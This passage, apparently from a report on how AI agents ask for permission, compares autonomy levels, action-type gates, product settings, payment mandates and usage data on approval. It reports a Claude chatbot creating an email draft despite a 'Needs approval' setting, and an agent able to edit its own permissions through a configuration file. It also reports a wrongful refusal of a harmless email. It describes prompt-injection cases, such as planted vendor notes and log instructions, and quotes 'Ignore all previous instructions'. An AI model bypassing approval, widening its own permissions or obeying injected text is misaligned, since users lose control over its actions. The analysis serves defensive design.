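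A single autonomy level is easy to state and check. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, argue that staff will apply an overly complex scheme inconsistently or ignore it. They describe a scheme for ExxonMobil, where lawyers and risk specialists assess agents alongside engineers. The scheme has two five-step scales, one for what an agent can do and one for what it may do. Capability sets the upper limit on permission, and the company then lowers the permitted level until it finds the risk acceptable. At the second permitted level, the agent only advises. At the third it acts under supervision, and at the fourth people set goals and limits but no longer approve individual steps.

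Levels may also help to assign responsibility. Zheng and colleagues say that an agent should not operate above the level of accountability that the organisation is prepared to accept. *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from the European think tank interface, draws on the UK's Automated Vehicles Act, which moves liability from the person in the car to the manufacturer or software developer once the vehicle reaches a certain level of autonomy. The brief recommends a similar shift for agents that leave their users little control. A court could tie that shift to a certified level more easily than to a list of 40 permissions. However, EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* reports that David Kaber, an engineer at North Carolina State University, listed among the criticisms of such scales that they "do not identify responsibility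 for system outcomes".

The other argument for overall limits is that some risks can't be seen in any single call. Feng and colleagues point out that simple errors can compound over many steps. If each step had an independent 99% chance of being right, a run of 100 steps would be free of errors only 37% of the time.

*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) emphasises that risk can also grow with the number of agents, because their permissions combine. If one agent can read payroll records and pass them to another that can write to outside contractors, the pair can leak salaries, although neither could alone. Zheng and colleagues therefore rate the capability of the whole system instead of its parts. A more capable agent also poses more risk because it can find more ways to reach a goal when a gate blocks the first.

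However, the levels ExxonMobil assigned depended on particular actions. One of its systems finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. It is capable of the fourth level, but the company runs it at the third because jobs that refill missing data can corrupt other systems. Another system helps engineers interpret some 20,000 field reports a year. It could act under supervision, but the company only lets it advise, partly because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once it is down the well. Feng and colleagues' approver level also depends on action types, since the user specifies in advance which actions need approval. They concede that it may be hard for an agent to determine which actions are consequential. An overall level therefore still requires someone to classify actions, at least at the levels where the agent does most of the work and a person approves some of it.

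### Three difficulties with action types

A gate on an action type works only if software can identify the action. Many agents have a shell, a program that runs whatever command it receives. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026), which compares tools for office agents, points out that a shell allows many actions in one step. For example, a single command can copy a customer file to a remote server and delete the original. A gate on a separate "delete" tool would miss this command, but a gate on every shell command would interrupt constantly.

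Inspecting the text of the command helps only to a limited extent. Waghmare and Sufi warn that a database query that begins with SELECT, the keyword for reading, can still call a function that changes data. They advise relaxing a rule only for narrow forms known to be safe, and never just because a dangerous word is absent. The alternative is to replace the shell with a catalogue of specific tools. Calling them one by one adds overhead, but the model can also write a short program that uses only those tools. This is mostly an engineering problem, but an organisation that insists on an unrestricted shell gives up much of the benefit of gating by action type.

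The same action can also be harmless in one place and disastrous in another. Podala Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, discusses agents that manage Kubernetes, software that runs applications across many servers. Its "scale" command sets how many copies of an application run. Setting it to five may be routine, while setting it to zero switches the application off, though on a test system even that may do no harm. A rule therefore has to depend on the details of the call and where it takes effect, as well as the name of the tool. However, Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, note that a very fine classification becomes a burden to maintain, although a coarse one blocks safe actions.

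The third difficulty remains even if every label is correct. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file named report.csv, which it then asks permission to send to the auditor. The tool is permitted, the recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, but sending the file would share the raw data that the user meant to withhold.

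Hossain and colleagues distinguish this kind of cumulative violation from a local violation, which is evident from the proposed call itself, such as a transfer to a forbidden recipient. A cumulative violation is visible only when the call is considered together with earlier steps. Requiring approval for every call would not reliably prevent it, because the user would see a request to copy some rows into a file, which breaks no rule, and later a request to send a file to the right person. The objection therefore applies as much to a cautious overall autonomy level that requires approval for each step as to gates on action types.

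Hossain and colleagues address this by recording where files come from. When an agent writes a file after reading several others, the system records all of those files, and the files they came from, as its sources, whether or not the agent copied from each. Before the email goes out, the system can show the user that the attachment derives from raw invoice rows. It can also check this against the original instruction and return one of three results: allowed, violation, or unknown if the record is incomplete.

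Waghmare and Sufi use a cruder rule, which treats any call that could send data out as irreversible once the agent has read data, unless every destination is on an approved list. They replayed 2,158 recorded agent runs, including 29 successful attacks in which they could identify the responsible action. The rule would have required approval for that action in all 29, compared with 18 for a simpler rule that requires approval for every change. On 1,209 harmless runs, it would have produced only nine more approval requests than the simpler rule's 1,895. But it would have flagged the 11 additional attacks only because it counts visiting a web page as a way to send data out, and a replay can't show whether a person would have refused approval. The rule would also add no protection in the invoice case if the auditor's address were on the approved list.

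Another approach restricts what an agent can combine in one session. Podala Narasimha cites the principle that serious harm usually requires three conditions at once: exposure to untrusted text, access to sensitive data or powers, and a way to communicate or change something outside. The software developer Simon Willison popularised this principle, and Meta formalised it. The invoice agent meets all three conditions. If one agent read the vendor's notes and another handled the invoices and email without seeing those notes, it would be much harder for the hidden instructions to reach the attachment.

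### How far the weapons analogy goes

The comparison with weapons holds on its main point, because a single autonomy rating describes an agent as poorly as it describes a drone. Spending caps and sandboxes also resemble the ICRC's limits on a weapon's task, area and time. In *Bounded Autonomy*, Schraagen (2024) argues that autonomy in weapon systems is always bounded, and the same is true of any agent with a finite set of tools.

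Automated recommendations can mislead the people who decide, and this weakness carries over to agents that need approval to act. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* cites two military examples, the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, and the Patriot missile system. A traveller who approves a fare faces a similar problem because they have usually seen only the flights the agent listed.

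The reasons for gating weapons and AI agents differ, however. The ethical objection to machines making life-and-death decisions would stand even if they never made a mistake. Gating a payment is meant to reduce expected loss, so the gate should be removed if the probability of a mistake falls far enough. A weapon's critical functions also follow from its purpose, whereas an agent's can change when it receives a new tool, and the danger of writing to a file depends on the file.

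Reading is also more dangerous for an agent than navigation is for a missile. An enemy can deceive a missile's sensors, but an attacker can give an agent a new task through the text it reads. In one of Podala Narasimha's scenarios, an attacker plants an instruction in a system log for any agent reading it to free capacity by scaling the checkout service to zero. If the military distinction is applied to agents, the ungated functions may therefore not be safe.

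### Combining action type with environment

Podala Narasimha addresses the problem of the production server with a grid that has action types as rows and environments as columns. The environments are development, where programmers try things out; staging, a copy used for rehearsal; and production, which serves real customers.

| Action type | Development | Staging | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
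| Observe | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
| Propose a change | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic, but a person reviews the proposal |
| Make a change | Automatic | Notify | Approval |
| Delete | Approval | Approval | Forbidden |

The second row provides much of the benefit, because an agent that can propose a change for a person to apply less often needs direct power over production. The server enforces the ban on deletion, so the ban holds even if an agent gets around the other checks.

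Podala Narasimha adds limits on the whole run, including budgets for changes and spending, and a circuit breaker that stops the agent after it repeatedly fails to repair the same object. These limits address runaway loops, which Podala Narasimha considers the most likely harm because they can happen without an attacker. The design is plausible, but Podala Narasimha supports it with argument and worked scenarios and does not measure how many attacks it stops or how much overhead it adds.

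*PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a system for scientific computing, applies the same idea to folders. Its agents can read freely and can edit files in the user's own project folders. They must ask before writing anywhere else in the user's home directory or submitting a computing job. The developers added the folder rule after trying the system, because an agent that wrote to a configuration file without asking could change its own permissions.

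Other designs keep an overall autonomy level but add finer controls. *Agentao* (2026) offers modes such as read-only and full access, then applies rules to individual calls, and it keeps checks on high-risk actions even in full-access mode. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) separates autonomy from permission, so an agent may have permission to take part in a payment and still need a person to confirm it. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) uses one scale for who must approve and another for what the agent's actions can affect. Reversibility belongs on the second scale, because approving a deletion does not make it reversible.

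None of these combinations detects the invoice leak by itself, because reading invoices and writing to an auditor may both be permitted in the same environment. Grids also grow quickly. Four action types in three environments make 12 cells, and adding two grades of data sensitivity would make 24. Someone has to set every cell correctly and revisit the settings whenever the agent gets a new tool.

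## What deployed agents ask permission for

Users of ChatGPT can connect it to other services, such as Gmail or Google Drive, and choose how freely it may use them. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, a help page for users, lists four settings:

- "Always ask" requires approval before ChatGPT reads or changes anything in a connected app.
- "Allow read actions" lets it read freely but requires approval for changes.
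- "Allow low-risk actions" also lets low-risk changes through, while higher-risk actions may need confirmation or meet a refusal.
- "Allow all actions" removes the extra prompts for every action the app supports, and OpenAI warns that it carries elevated risk.

These levels differ in which types of action the agent can take without asking, although they look like levels of overall autonomy. The second level depends on the difference between reading and changing. The third depends on risk, which OpenAI explains much as the researchers who classify agent actions do. OpenAI says an action may need more review if it can affect another service, expose sensitive information or be hard to undo. Its examples are sending messages, creating, editing or deleting files, changing account or sharing settings, buying things, and sharing personal data.

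xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, gives similar advice to users of its Grok Bot. It recommends explicit boundaries for messages, publishing, purchases, deletion, changes to permissions or production systems, and the acceptance of legal terms. Companies seem to find it fairly easy to agree on which kinds of action deserve a check. It is harder to say which actions within a kind are harmless. OpenAI's examples put creating a file and deleting one on the same line, although a new itinerary in the traveller's own folder is much easier to undo than the loss of an old one.

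Suppose the calendar, the email, the hotel booking and the payment for the Lisbon trip all run through connected apps. Under "Always ask", the agent makes four requests. Under "Allow read actions", it makes three, because it can open the calendar without asking. Under "Allow low-risk actions", it may well make the same three, since paying, sending and deleting are all among the riskier examples. That setting would save the traveller time only on small changes that ChatGPT rates as low-risk, which the help page does not list.

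The settings can also differ between accounts, so a user with a private and a work mailbox can let ChatGPT read one freely and require approval for the other. OpenAI leaves the most permissive setting, "Allow all actions", out of the standard menu that covers every app at once, though it may be available for a single app or account.

Users can also change the rules when they respond to an approval request. The request may let them allow the action once, allow future low-risk actions on the same account, or always allow supported actions. This is convenient, but it encourages people to make a lasting decision when they most want the task to continue. OpenAI withholds "Always allow" from members of managed workspaces and for actions that need additional safety review. It may also refuse a sensitive action without showing the user a request.

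Administrators in a company or school set limits that apply on top of the user's own. OpenAI suggests in its training material that a school district that doesn't need ChatGPT to list recent files can disable that action and leave search available. It warns on its help page that blocking an app's direct actions may not block information that ChatGPT retrieves from a synced copy of the same data. Changing a permission also leaves the account connected.

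### A walkthrough of five agents

Documentation describes the rules a company intends its product to follow, but someone has to use the product to see what it does. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in late May and early June 2026: the Claude and ChatGPT chatbots, the desktop agent Claude Cowork, Codex, and ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a browser on a remote computer.

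The researchers set up each agent in a clean environment with a new account and looked through its menus for permission settings. Then they granted a few permissions, such as access to a Gmail account made for the experiment or to one folder on the computer, and assigned tasks the agent should have been able to do. They repeated the tasks in a fresh session under each available setting. Finally, they withdrew the permissions and checked whether the agent still had access.

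The Claude chatbot offered three settings for each permission: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". With "Needs approval" selected for creating email drafts, Claude created a draft without asking. The browser's log showed the request tagged as not requiring approval. When Michael and Roesner asked why, Claude answered that it had inferred permission from their prompt. They concluded that under this setting a model sometimes decides for the user without notice. Users could prevent this only by removing the agent's access to the tool.

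The log is good evidence that the user was never asked for approval, and Michael and Roesner reproduced the result at least three times in June and July. They reported it to Anthropic on 2 July. Claude's explanation is weaker evidence, because a model's account of its behaviour may not match what the software did. The action was mild, since the user had asked for a draft and a draft isn't sent to anyone. A person who chooses "Needs approval" has still decided to be asked, even though Anthropic could reasonably argue that asking again would waste the user's time. Nothing in the setting's name suggests that a model may override that decision.

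Michael and Roesner found no way to revoke Claude Cowork's access within the app once a user had let it read or delete files in a folder. A new session started without the old permissions, but the earlier session stayed in the history and still had them when reopened. As far as the researchers could determine, a user could permanently remove the access only through the operating system's own controls, where available, or by uninstalling the app. A single approval to delete files therefore also covered later deletions that nobody had proposed when the user gave it.

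A survey by Evie Zhang and Ge Wang found problems with permissions in 18 web agents, including missing or deceptive options for revoking them. Users of those agents chose a permission for one interaction, but the system applied a broader one.

Codex was more open about its automated reviewer, which was off by default and which users could disable at any time. When it was on, it applied to every tool in the session, so a programmer could not let it decide on file edits while personally approving messages. Codex does, however, accept separate rules for particular commands. Claude Code has a comparable auto mode, in which a model decides on approvals, and another mode that bypasses permissions without any reviewer.

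The ChatGPT chatbot asked for permission most often, requiring explicit approval for every action that a permission covered. Michael and Roesner found no way to approve actions in advance, but OpenAI's help page describes several. Either they examined a different version of the product from the one on the help page, or the options depended on account type, which is possible according to the help page.

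ChatGPT's agent mode had no permissions for the user to set. OpenAI warns users that once they sign the agent in to websites or enable apps, it can reach sensitive data such as emails, files and account settings. In its remote browser, the agent freely did things that needed approval in the ordinary chat, such as opening Gmail. The approval requirement therefore covered only one route to the same mailbox. A rule about an action type protects the user only if it covers every route to the same consequence.

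Michael and Roesner also saw an automated check make an agent stricter. When they asked ChatGPT to send an email containing the words "Ignore all previous instructions", a common form of attack on language models, it refused, citing OpenAI's safety checks. The message was harmless, so this was a wrongful denial, though it did little harm.

Their main complaint is that users of commercial agents must choose between constant permission requests and a reviewer they can neither see nor control. The walkthrough supports this for the settings they tried, but it cannot show how often a reviewer replaces the user or how often the reviewer is wrong. Outsiders cannot inspect the internal rules of these closed products, and the same request may produce different behaviour on another day.

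### Agents that work while the user is away

Dots, which OpenAI launched in September 2026, complicate approval because they keep working between conversations, each on its own computer in the cloud. OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* tells users that they choose what their dot can do on its own and can pause the whole agent at any time. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also describes Custom Rules, through which users set their preferences for action, and a separate check before a dot acts.

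When nobody is using it, a dot searches the user's connected apps for ways to help. Reynar (2026) notes in *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* that the dot does this with read-only tools. These tools can't send or delete anything, but a message planted in the user's inbox could still influence what the dot proposes in the morning.

Reynar also retells an example from OpenAI's launch. An early tester's dot noticed that he had forgotten to invoice a publication, prepared the invoice, and sent it after he approved. The dot read and drafted without asking but paused before sending anything to an outsider, as supporters of gating by action type recommend. However, this is a single success that OpenAI selected, and it doesn't show what the dot would have done if the tester had been unavailable.

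xAI says that when Grok Bot requests approval in a conversation the user is in, the request stays open. If the request comes from work that started without the user, such as a scheduled routine, it expires after about ten minutes. Expiry keeps old approvals from taking effect after circumstances have changed, but it also means that an agent working overnight may stop at its first risky step. This gives users a reason to choose "Always allow" in advance.

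On 2 December 2026, ChatGPT dots gained the ability to sign in to websites with saved passwords. As Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) explains, the dot asks to sign in, the user checks the address and approves, and the dot stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears the browser's cookies. OpenAI says the model never sees passwords that come from the password manager 1Password. It also warns that a web page with hidden instructions may still get past its defences.

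Approving a sign-in, unlike approving a payment, can make several other types of action possible. Once the traveller lets a dot sign in to the hotel's website, it may be able to read old bookings, cancel new ones or change a stored address. Hiding the password prevents one kind of theft but does not limit these actions. Whether the dot asks again before it cancels a booking depends on the user's Custom Rules and on OpenAI's separate check. Account access is therefore a poor fit for a list of action types.

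### The rules side by side

In the design Google described in December 2025 for its Chrome browser agent, a separate model checks each planned action against the user's goal. This model receives a description of the action but not the web page, so text hidden in the page can't reach it directly. The browser also asks the user before the agent opens certain sensitive sites (such as banks), signs in with a saved password, makes a purchase or sends a message.

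The table compares these rules. "Free" means the action runs without approval, and "user's choice" means the user can allow it, require approval or forbid it. A dash means the source in the last column doesn't specify a rule. The payment rule for dots comes from ChatGPT Wallet, the payment service described in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'* (Constantin, 2026).

| Product and setting | Reading | Editing | Deleting | Sending | Paying | Account access | Source and date |
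|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT apps, "Always ask" | Asks | Asks | Asks | Asks | Asks | Asks | OpenAI, undated |
| ChatGPT apps, "Allow low-risk actions" | Free if low-risk | May ask or block | May ask or block | May ask or block | May ask or block | May ask or block | OpenAI, undated |
| ChatGPT agent mode | Free | — | — | — | — | — | Michael and Roesner, June 2026 |
| OpenAI's dots | Free in connected apps | — | — | Asked in one reported case | Asks for each Wallet purchase | Asks, then stays signed in | Reynar, October; Constantin, November; Xcelcor, December 2026 |
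| Claude app | User's choice | User's choice, but a model may approve | User's choice | User's choice | — | — | Michael and Roesner, June 2026 |
| Claude Cowork | Asks, then free for the session | — | Asks, then free for the session | — | — | — | Michael and Roesner, June 2026 |
| Claude Code, with the user's own rules | User's choice | User's choice | User's choice, by command | User's choice, by command | — | — | Anthropic's documentation, 2026 |
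| Codex, reviewer off | Asks at the sandbox boundary | Asks at the sandbox boundary | Asks at the sandbox boundary | Asks at the sandbox boundary | — | — | OpenAI's documentation, 2026 |
| Codex, reviewer on | Reviewed by a model at the boundary | Reviewed by a model at the boundary | Reviewed by a model at the boundary | Reviewed by a model at the boundary | — | — | Michael and Roesner, June 2026 |
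| Google's agent in Chrome | Asks on certain sensitive sites | Reviewed by a model | Reviewed by a model | Reviewed by a model, then asks | Reviewed by a model, then asks | Reviewed by a model, then asks | Google, December 2025 |

The consumer products base their permission rules on an action's consequences, from reading at one end to paying at the other, while the two coding agents base theirs mainly on tool, command and location. In this comparison, Codex has no separate rule for deletion, only for whether a command stays inside the sandbox. That is sensible for code, because a programmer can often restore a file from an earlier version, but it is less helpful for a folder of family photographs in the sandbox.

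Almost every row also depends on user settings. One person's ChatGPT may ask before opening a calendar while another's sends email without asking, so comparing companies can mislead if it ignores their users' choices. The table also doesn't show how much of the proposed action the user sees when an agent asks. A request that showed an email's recipient but only part of its text would still count as asking, even if the hidden part mentioned a medical appointment.

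### Designs that would ask less often

Researchers have proposed many alternatives to constant requests and an opaque reviewer. Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 systems that let individual users determine an agent's permissions, eight of them from peer-reviewed publications. They note that a single policy won't suit every customer. For example, a product could block passport details from going to any website except a recognised airline's. This would frustrate a traveller who uses a small specialist booking service, and it would fail to protect one who never wants to share a passport number.

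The systems differ in how they obtain the user's rules. In six, the user writes them in ordinary language, for example "never email anyone outside my company". Others offer a menu like the one for app permissions on a phone, with choices such as "always", "once" and "never". One system, AgentSpec, accepts rules as program code, which can express nearly any rule but suits few users. Five have a model predict the rules from the request or the circumstances instead of asking the user. Another predicts them from a limited set of the user's past decisions.

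Predicting what a user will approve reduces the number of requests, but it resembles what Claude did with the email draft. A person who approved three payments to an airline may not want a fourth to go through unseen. Michael and Roesner found two systems that update their rules from such decisions without letting the user prevent or reverse the update. Only six of the 21 systems clearly let users change or revoke permissions later, and two of those six allow it only between sessions. The commercial agents did better on this point than most of the research systems.

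The systems also differ in how they enforce the rules. Twelve use deterministic enforcement, in which ordinary software or the user checks each action, so the result does not depend on a model's judgement. Some also track data, labelling information as private or public and stopping private information from reaching a public destination. In the supplier invoice case, such a system could label the raw rows as private and refuse to attach them to the auditor's email. This protection depends on correct labels, but users often label only their own request, not the outside documents or the tools.

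Michael and Roesner want a single system to combine low effort for the user, rules with a precise formal meaning, and deterministic enforcement. None of the 21 systems fully achieves all three. Twelve reduce the user's effort, and of those, five also enforce rules deterministically and two others have formal rules. AC4A and Prudentia come closest, but AC4A never spells out its formal rules, and Prudentia relies on asking the user frequent questions.

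They think the combination is technically feasible, since every pair of aims except low effort and formal rules already overlaps substantially. That may be too hopeful, because the missing pair is the difficult one. Writing a precise rule takes effort, and a user who just types "don't spend too much" gives the software nothing exact to enforce. Precise rules are easier to write for payments, because a price is already a number.

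### Paying through ChatGPT Wallet

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet on 13 November 2026 for American subscribers to its Pro plan. It lets a dot buy things without seeing the user's card details. According to Constantin, a purchase works as follows:

1. The user adds a card once.
2. The dot finds the items and prepares the purchase.
3. The user reviews the items, the total and the card.
4. The user approves with a security check, such as Face ID or a fingerprint scan.
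5. The payment network issues a payment token, a substitute for the card with its own number, security code and expiry date.
6. The business charges the token, and OpenAI's system keeps a record of what the user allowed.

The fingerprint makes it hard for the agent, or for someone holding an unlocked phone, to approve a purchase in the user's place. The token keeps the real card number from both the agent and the business, so neither can leak it. Neither safeguard stops a traveller from approving a fare for the wrong week by mistake.

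The Wallet also avoids much of the difficulty software has in recognising action types. An agent that never receives a card number can't type it into another form, so it has to go through the gate to pay with that card. This works only if the agent has no other way to pay. A dot that has signed in to a shop where the user has a stored card may have one, and then the user depends on the dot's other rules.

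A Wallet purchase would list the €60 seat upgrade that the traveller's €400 cap allowed and show the €370 total, so the traveller could refuse it. Approval for each purchase can therefore catch overreach that a spending limit permits, but only if the person reads the screen.

OpenAI expects users eventually "to delegate purchases entirely to their agent" within spending limits, purchase categories or time periods, according to a company statement quoted in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026). The company says these advance approvals would have stronger safeguards, including biometric checks and clear records.

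Visa expects the same change. Global News reports that Visa promised built-in spending limits and mandatory approvals for purchases through ChatGPT, after banks and retailers raised concerns about overspending, wrong items and fraud claims. But Forestell, a Visa executive, told Ortutay and Sweet (2026) of the Associated Press that people would approve most purchases only at first. After a thousand approvals, Forestell suggested, the agent might ask, "Do you want me to just not check?"

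A thousand uneventful purchases are some evidence that the next one will be fine, so the offer has some basis. But they are much better evidence about groceries from a familiar shop than about a flight from an unknown website. If the user could accept the offer for groceries alone, the agent would still need approval for the kinds of purchases it has rarely made. This favors the purchase categories that OpenAI mentions over a single switch for all spending.

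### Signed mandates

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, sets out how such advance approval could work across different agents, shops and payment companies. It centres on the mandate, a digitally signed record of what the user authorised. If anyone changes the record afterwards, the signature no longer matches, so the shop or bank can detect the change.

When the user is present, the agent fills a cart and the user signs a cart mandate, which fixes the items and the price. If the user will be absent, they sign an intent mandate beforehand that sets conditions for a purchase, such as a maximum price and a time period, and the agent may buy once an offer meets them. The card network and the bank receive a payment mandate, which records that an agent took part and whether the user was present.

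If the traveller signs a cart containing the €310 flight to Lisbon and the agent then adds the €60 upgrade, the cart no longer matches the one the traveller signed, and the payment should fail. An intent mandate, by contrast, is a signed scope limit. If the traveller signs one for a flight costing up to €400, the €370 purchase meets the price condition. To exclude the upgrade, the traveller would have to say so in the mandate.

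The wording of the limit also matters. A cap of €400 per purchase would allow three purchases of €390, or €1,170 in total, while a cap of €400 overall would stop the second. People who write a mandate for an agent that buys without asking them have to anticipate such cases, which they would not need to do if they approved each purchase.

A signature establishes what the user authorised, but not whether the user understood it or the agent chose well. If hidden text on a website leads the agent to prefer a worse flight, the traveller may still sign a valid mandate for it, and that signature could count against them in a later dispute. OpenAI says that Wallet users keep their card's protection in eligible disputes, such as those over a defective item, but that example doesn't cover a flight the user approved in haste.

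Mandates may be more useful to the businesses that agents deal with, which have their own reasons to distrust them. OpenAI acknowledges that fraud systems can mistake an agent's legitimate purchase for fraud and decline it. Some businesses refuse agents outright. Steele reports that Amazon blocked Meta's personal agent, Muse, from shopping on its site almost immediately, and that United Airlines announced restrictions on agents that reach its systems directly or through travel agencies. These restrictions apply regardless of the user's settings. Even if a traveller lets the agent search freely but personally reviews the fare and approves the payment with a fingerprint, United can still reject the booking because an agent made it.

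## Usage data and surveys on what people let agents do

Most agent products leave some decisions about approval to users, so an agent's oversight depends partly on what they choose. The largest published record of those choices is Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy. It uses a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API, which other developers use to build agents on Claude, and sessions in Claude Code, where Anthropic can follow a task from start to finish.

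### What a million tool calls show

For privacy reasons, the researchers could not inspect the API calls, so Claude read each call with the surrounding instructions and conversation, and labelled it. By these labels, 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of calls, and 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible. Anthropic gives the example of sending an email to a customer.

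The figures for oversight are probably too high. When Anthropic checked the labels, Claude was nearly always right that no person was involved, but it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, for instance when an agent was only analysing a message that someone had written. The company therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. The 80% also describes agents rather than individual calls, so an agent that cannot delete files may count as having a safeguard even when it sends an email that nobody has checked. Safeguards look scarcer in data on tools. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) reports that 60.7% of pairings of an application with a destructive tool had no enforced approval.

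The 0.8% amounts to about 8,000 calls, and the share looks small because Anthropic counted calls rather than tasks. If an agent edits files 200 times and then emails a customer, only one call in 201 is irreversible, but the task still has an irreversible result. Nearly half the sampled calls came from software engineering, where long runs of file edits are normal. For the Lisbon trip, three of the five tool calls are hard or impossible to undo. The overall share could therefore rise simply because more people use agents for errands and customer service.

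The three percentages also don't show how much the groups of calls overlap. If people were involved in irreversible calls as often as in other calls, about 2,200 of the 8,000 irreversible calls ran without human involvement. The number would be much lower if developers had put their approval steps before irreversible calls.

Data from outside Anthropic suggest that agents are shifting from reading to acting. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) tracks downloads of tools built on the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other services. Tools that change something rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. The downloads cover agents from many providers, but they don't show whether an agent ever called the tool. Much of the growth came from general-purpose tools, such as those that operate a browser or a whole computer. A tool that clicks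 a mouse can pay, send or delete, so its name is little help in deciding which actions need approval.

### Risk and autonomy scored separately

Anthropic scored risk and autonomy separately to find out whether people give agents less freedom when the stakes are higher, which a single combined score could not have shown. A risk score of 1 means that an action would have no consequences if it went wrong, and 10 means that it could cause substantial harm. A low autonomy score means that the agent appears to be following explicit instructions, and a high score means that it appears to be operating independently. The researchers then grouped similar tool calls into clusters and averaged the scores in each cluster.

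| Cluster of tool calls | Risk | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Routine checks that a system is still running | 1.1 | 8.0 |
| Cryptocurrency trades for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Deploying bug fixes to live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Moving sodium and other reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Planting hidden code that steals access keys | 6.0 | 8.0 |

The two scores often differ, so an overall limit on autonomy would restrict the harmless system checks more than the handling of sodium. Few clusters scored high on both, and Anthropic believes that many of those, including the theft of access keys, were security tests.

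The scores don't fit a simple list of action types much better. Trading cryptocurrency, which spends money, scored only half as high for risk as showing a patient's medical records, which is a form of reading. Automatic meeting reminders, which send messages, scored lower still. Claude seems to have scored each call more by what was at stake than by the type of action. The scores may also be inaccurate, since Anthropic couldn't tell whether the trades were real and recommends using the scores only to compare actions with one another.

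Claude also scored each call separately, because Anthropic has no reliable way to link API requests into sessions. In the supplier invoice case, copying rows into a file and emailing an approved auditor might both have received low scores. The study therefore can't measure cumulative violations, and its low average risk isn't evidence that they are rare.

### How oversight changes with experience

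In Claude Code, people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share is over 40%. Users also interrupt the agent more often as they gain experience. Those with around 10 sessions interrupt in 5% of turns (a turn is the work Claude does before it stops), and more experienced users interrupt in about 9%.

Anthropic concludes that experienced users shift their oversight from approving each step to watching and stepping in. The two trends fit that conclusion, but they also have other possible explanations. Claude Code required approval by default at the time, so part of the rise in auto-approval may come from users discovering the setting. The data also cover only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time the study appeared averaged about five a day. Such heavy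 users may have been more relaxed about permissions from the start.

People most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because it was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). These interruptions show that people paid attention to the quality and pace of the work, but they are weak evidence that anyone would have stopped a dangerous command, particularly one that takes a second to run.

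For *SWE-chat*, an independent dataset, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions that open-source developers had agreed to make public. In the Claude Code sessions, which they examined separately for comparison with Anthropic's results, users interrupted in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, depending on how the agent and the developer shared the coding. Claude asked a clarifying question in only about 3% of turns. Anthropic, by contrast, had reported that Claude paused to ask more often than people interrupted. The SWE-chat developers are early adopters who volunteered their logs, so these results may not hold for users in general, but they seem to weaken the claim that Claude limits its own autonomy by asking questions.

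Baumann and colleagues also found that users pushed back after roughly 46% of prompts, by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. Most oversight in these sessions therefore came after the agent had acted. Reviewing work afterwards is better suited to code than to email, because a developer can inspect code before adding it to the project.

People also have more to oversee than they did. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 10% of Codex users run three or more agents at once at some point each week. Between January and June 2026, the share of individual users who set Codex at least one task that would take an experienced person over eight hours grew nearly tenfold. A person can't approve every step of several such jobs and still do other work. On Anthropic's API, 87% of calls on the simplest tasks had some form of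 human involvement, compared with 67% on complex ones.

### What a 93% approval rate means

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that users accept 93% of permission requests and that answering so many leads to approval fatigue. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97% and suggested that many users were approving by reflex.

That may be true, but we can't tell from the approval rate. If three of 100 requests are harmful, a careful user refuses those three, while a careless user might approve them and refuse three harmless ones out of irritation. Both users approve 97% of requests. Telling them apart requires knowing which requests should have been refused.

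OpenAI's automated reviewer shows that a high approval rate can arise without fatigue. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox, and the other 720 would each have interrupted a user in manual mode. The reviewer approved 713 of the 720 and refused seven. A model doesn't tire of reviewing requests, so the 99% approval rate probably means that most were harmless, although the reviewer may have missed some that weren't. Cursor, a rival coding tool, reports that only about 7% of chats under its own automated reviewer lead to an interruption.

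Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests. So people do say no when a question engages them. But they usually reject plans as a matter of preference. A developer may want a different design without thinking the first one dangerous, so the gap between the two rates reflects preference as well as any difference in attention.

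Usage data also reflects where people want control. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 interactive sessions and attributes around 70% of planning decisions to the user and around 80% of execution decisions to Claude. Someone who leaves the choice of commands to the agent has little reason to study each one. Only a test that plants harmful requests can directly measure how closely people check commands. In one such experiment by Anthropic, paid testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands.

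### How users escape the requests

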